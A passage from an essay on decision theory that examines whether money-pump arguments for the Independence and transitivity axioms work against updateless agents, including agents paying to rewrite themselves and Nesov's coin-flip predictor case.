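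Transitivity keeps more of its support. An updateless candidate with circular preferences can avoid losing money by picking any policy that doesn't end with a soured A, but it has no best policy. So an agent that wants to be updateless has a reason to avoid circular preferences.

To make the money-pump argument work against updateless agents, a defender needs further premises about how agents modify themselves. For example, the defender could assume that the updateless contestant would rewrite herself to take the million once she sees the wheel stop on green. This requires her to use one method to decide what to do and a different one to decide whether to change that method. Rewriting herself is also an action, so if she chose it by the same policy she uses to refuse the cash, she would not do it.

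It is more plausible that agents start out looking only forward and have to pay to change. Suppose the contestant is such an agent, and before the spin she can pay $1 to modify herself so that she will turn down the host's cash. She pays, just as she paid the host to cancel his offer. This is a money pump, but it works only once. It leaves her a dollar poorer and updateless, and she still violates Independence.

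The predictive version of the argument therefore has a problem if capable agents can rewrite themselves, because the losses that are supposed to push them towards the axioms could push them towards updatelessness instead. An agent that expects to meet predictors like Nesov's has an extra reason to become updateless, since satisfying Independence wouldn't earn it the $10,000. This reason applies only to coins that haven't yet landed. An agent that still looks only forward, and learns of the game after the coin lands tails, would do best by its own standards to keep the $100 and rewrite itself afterwards.
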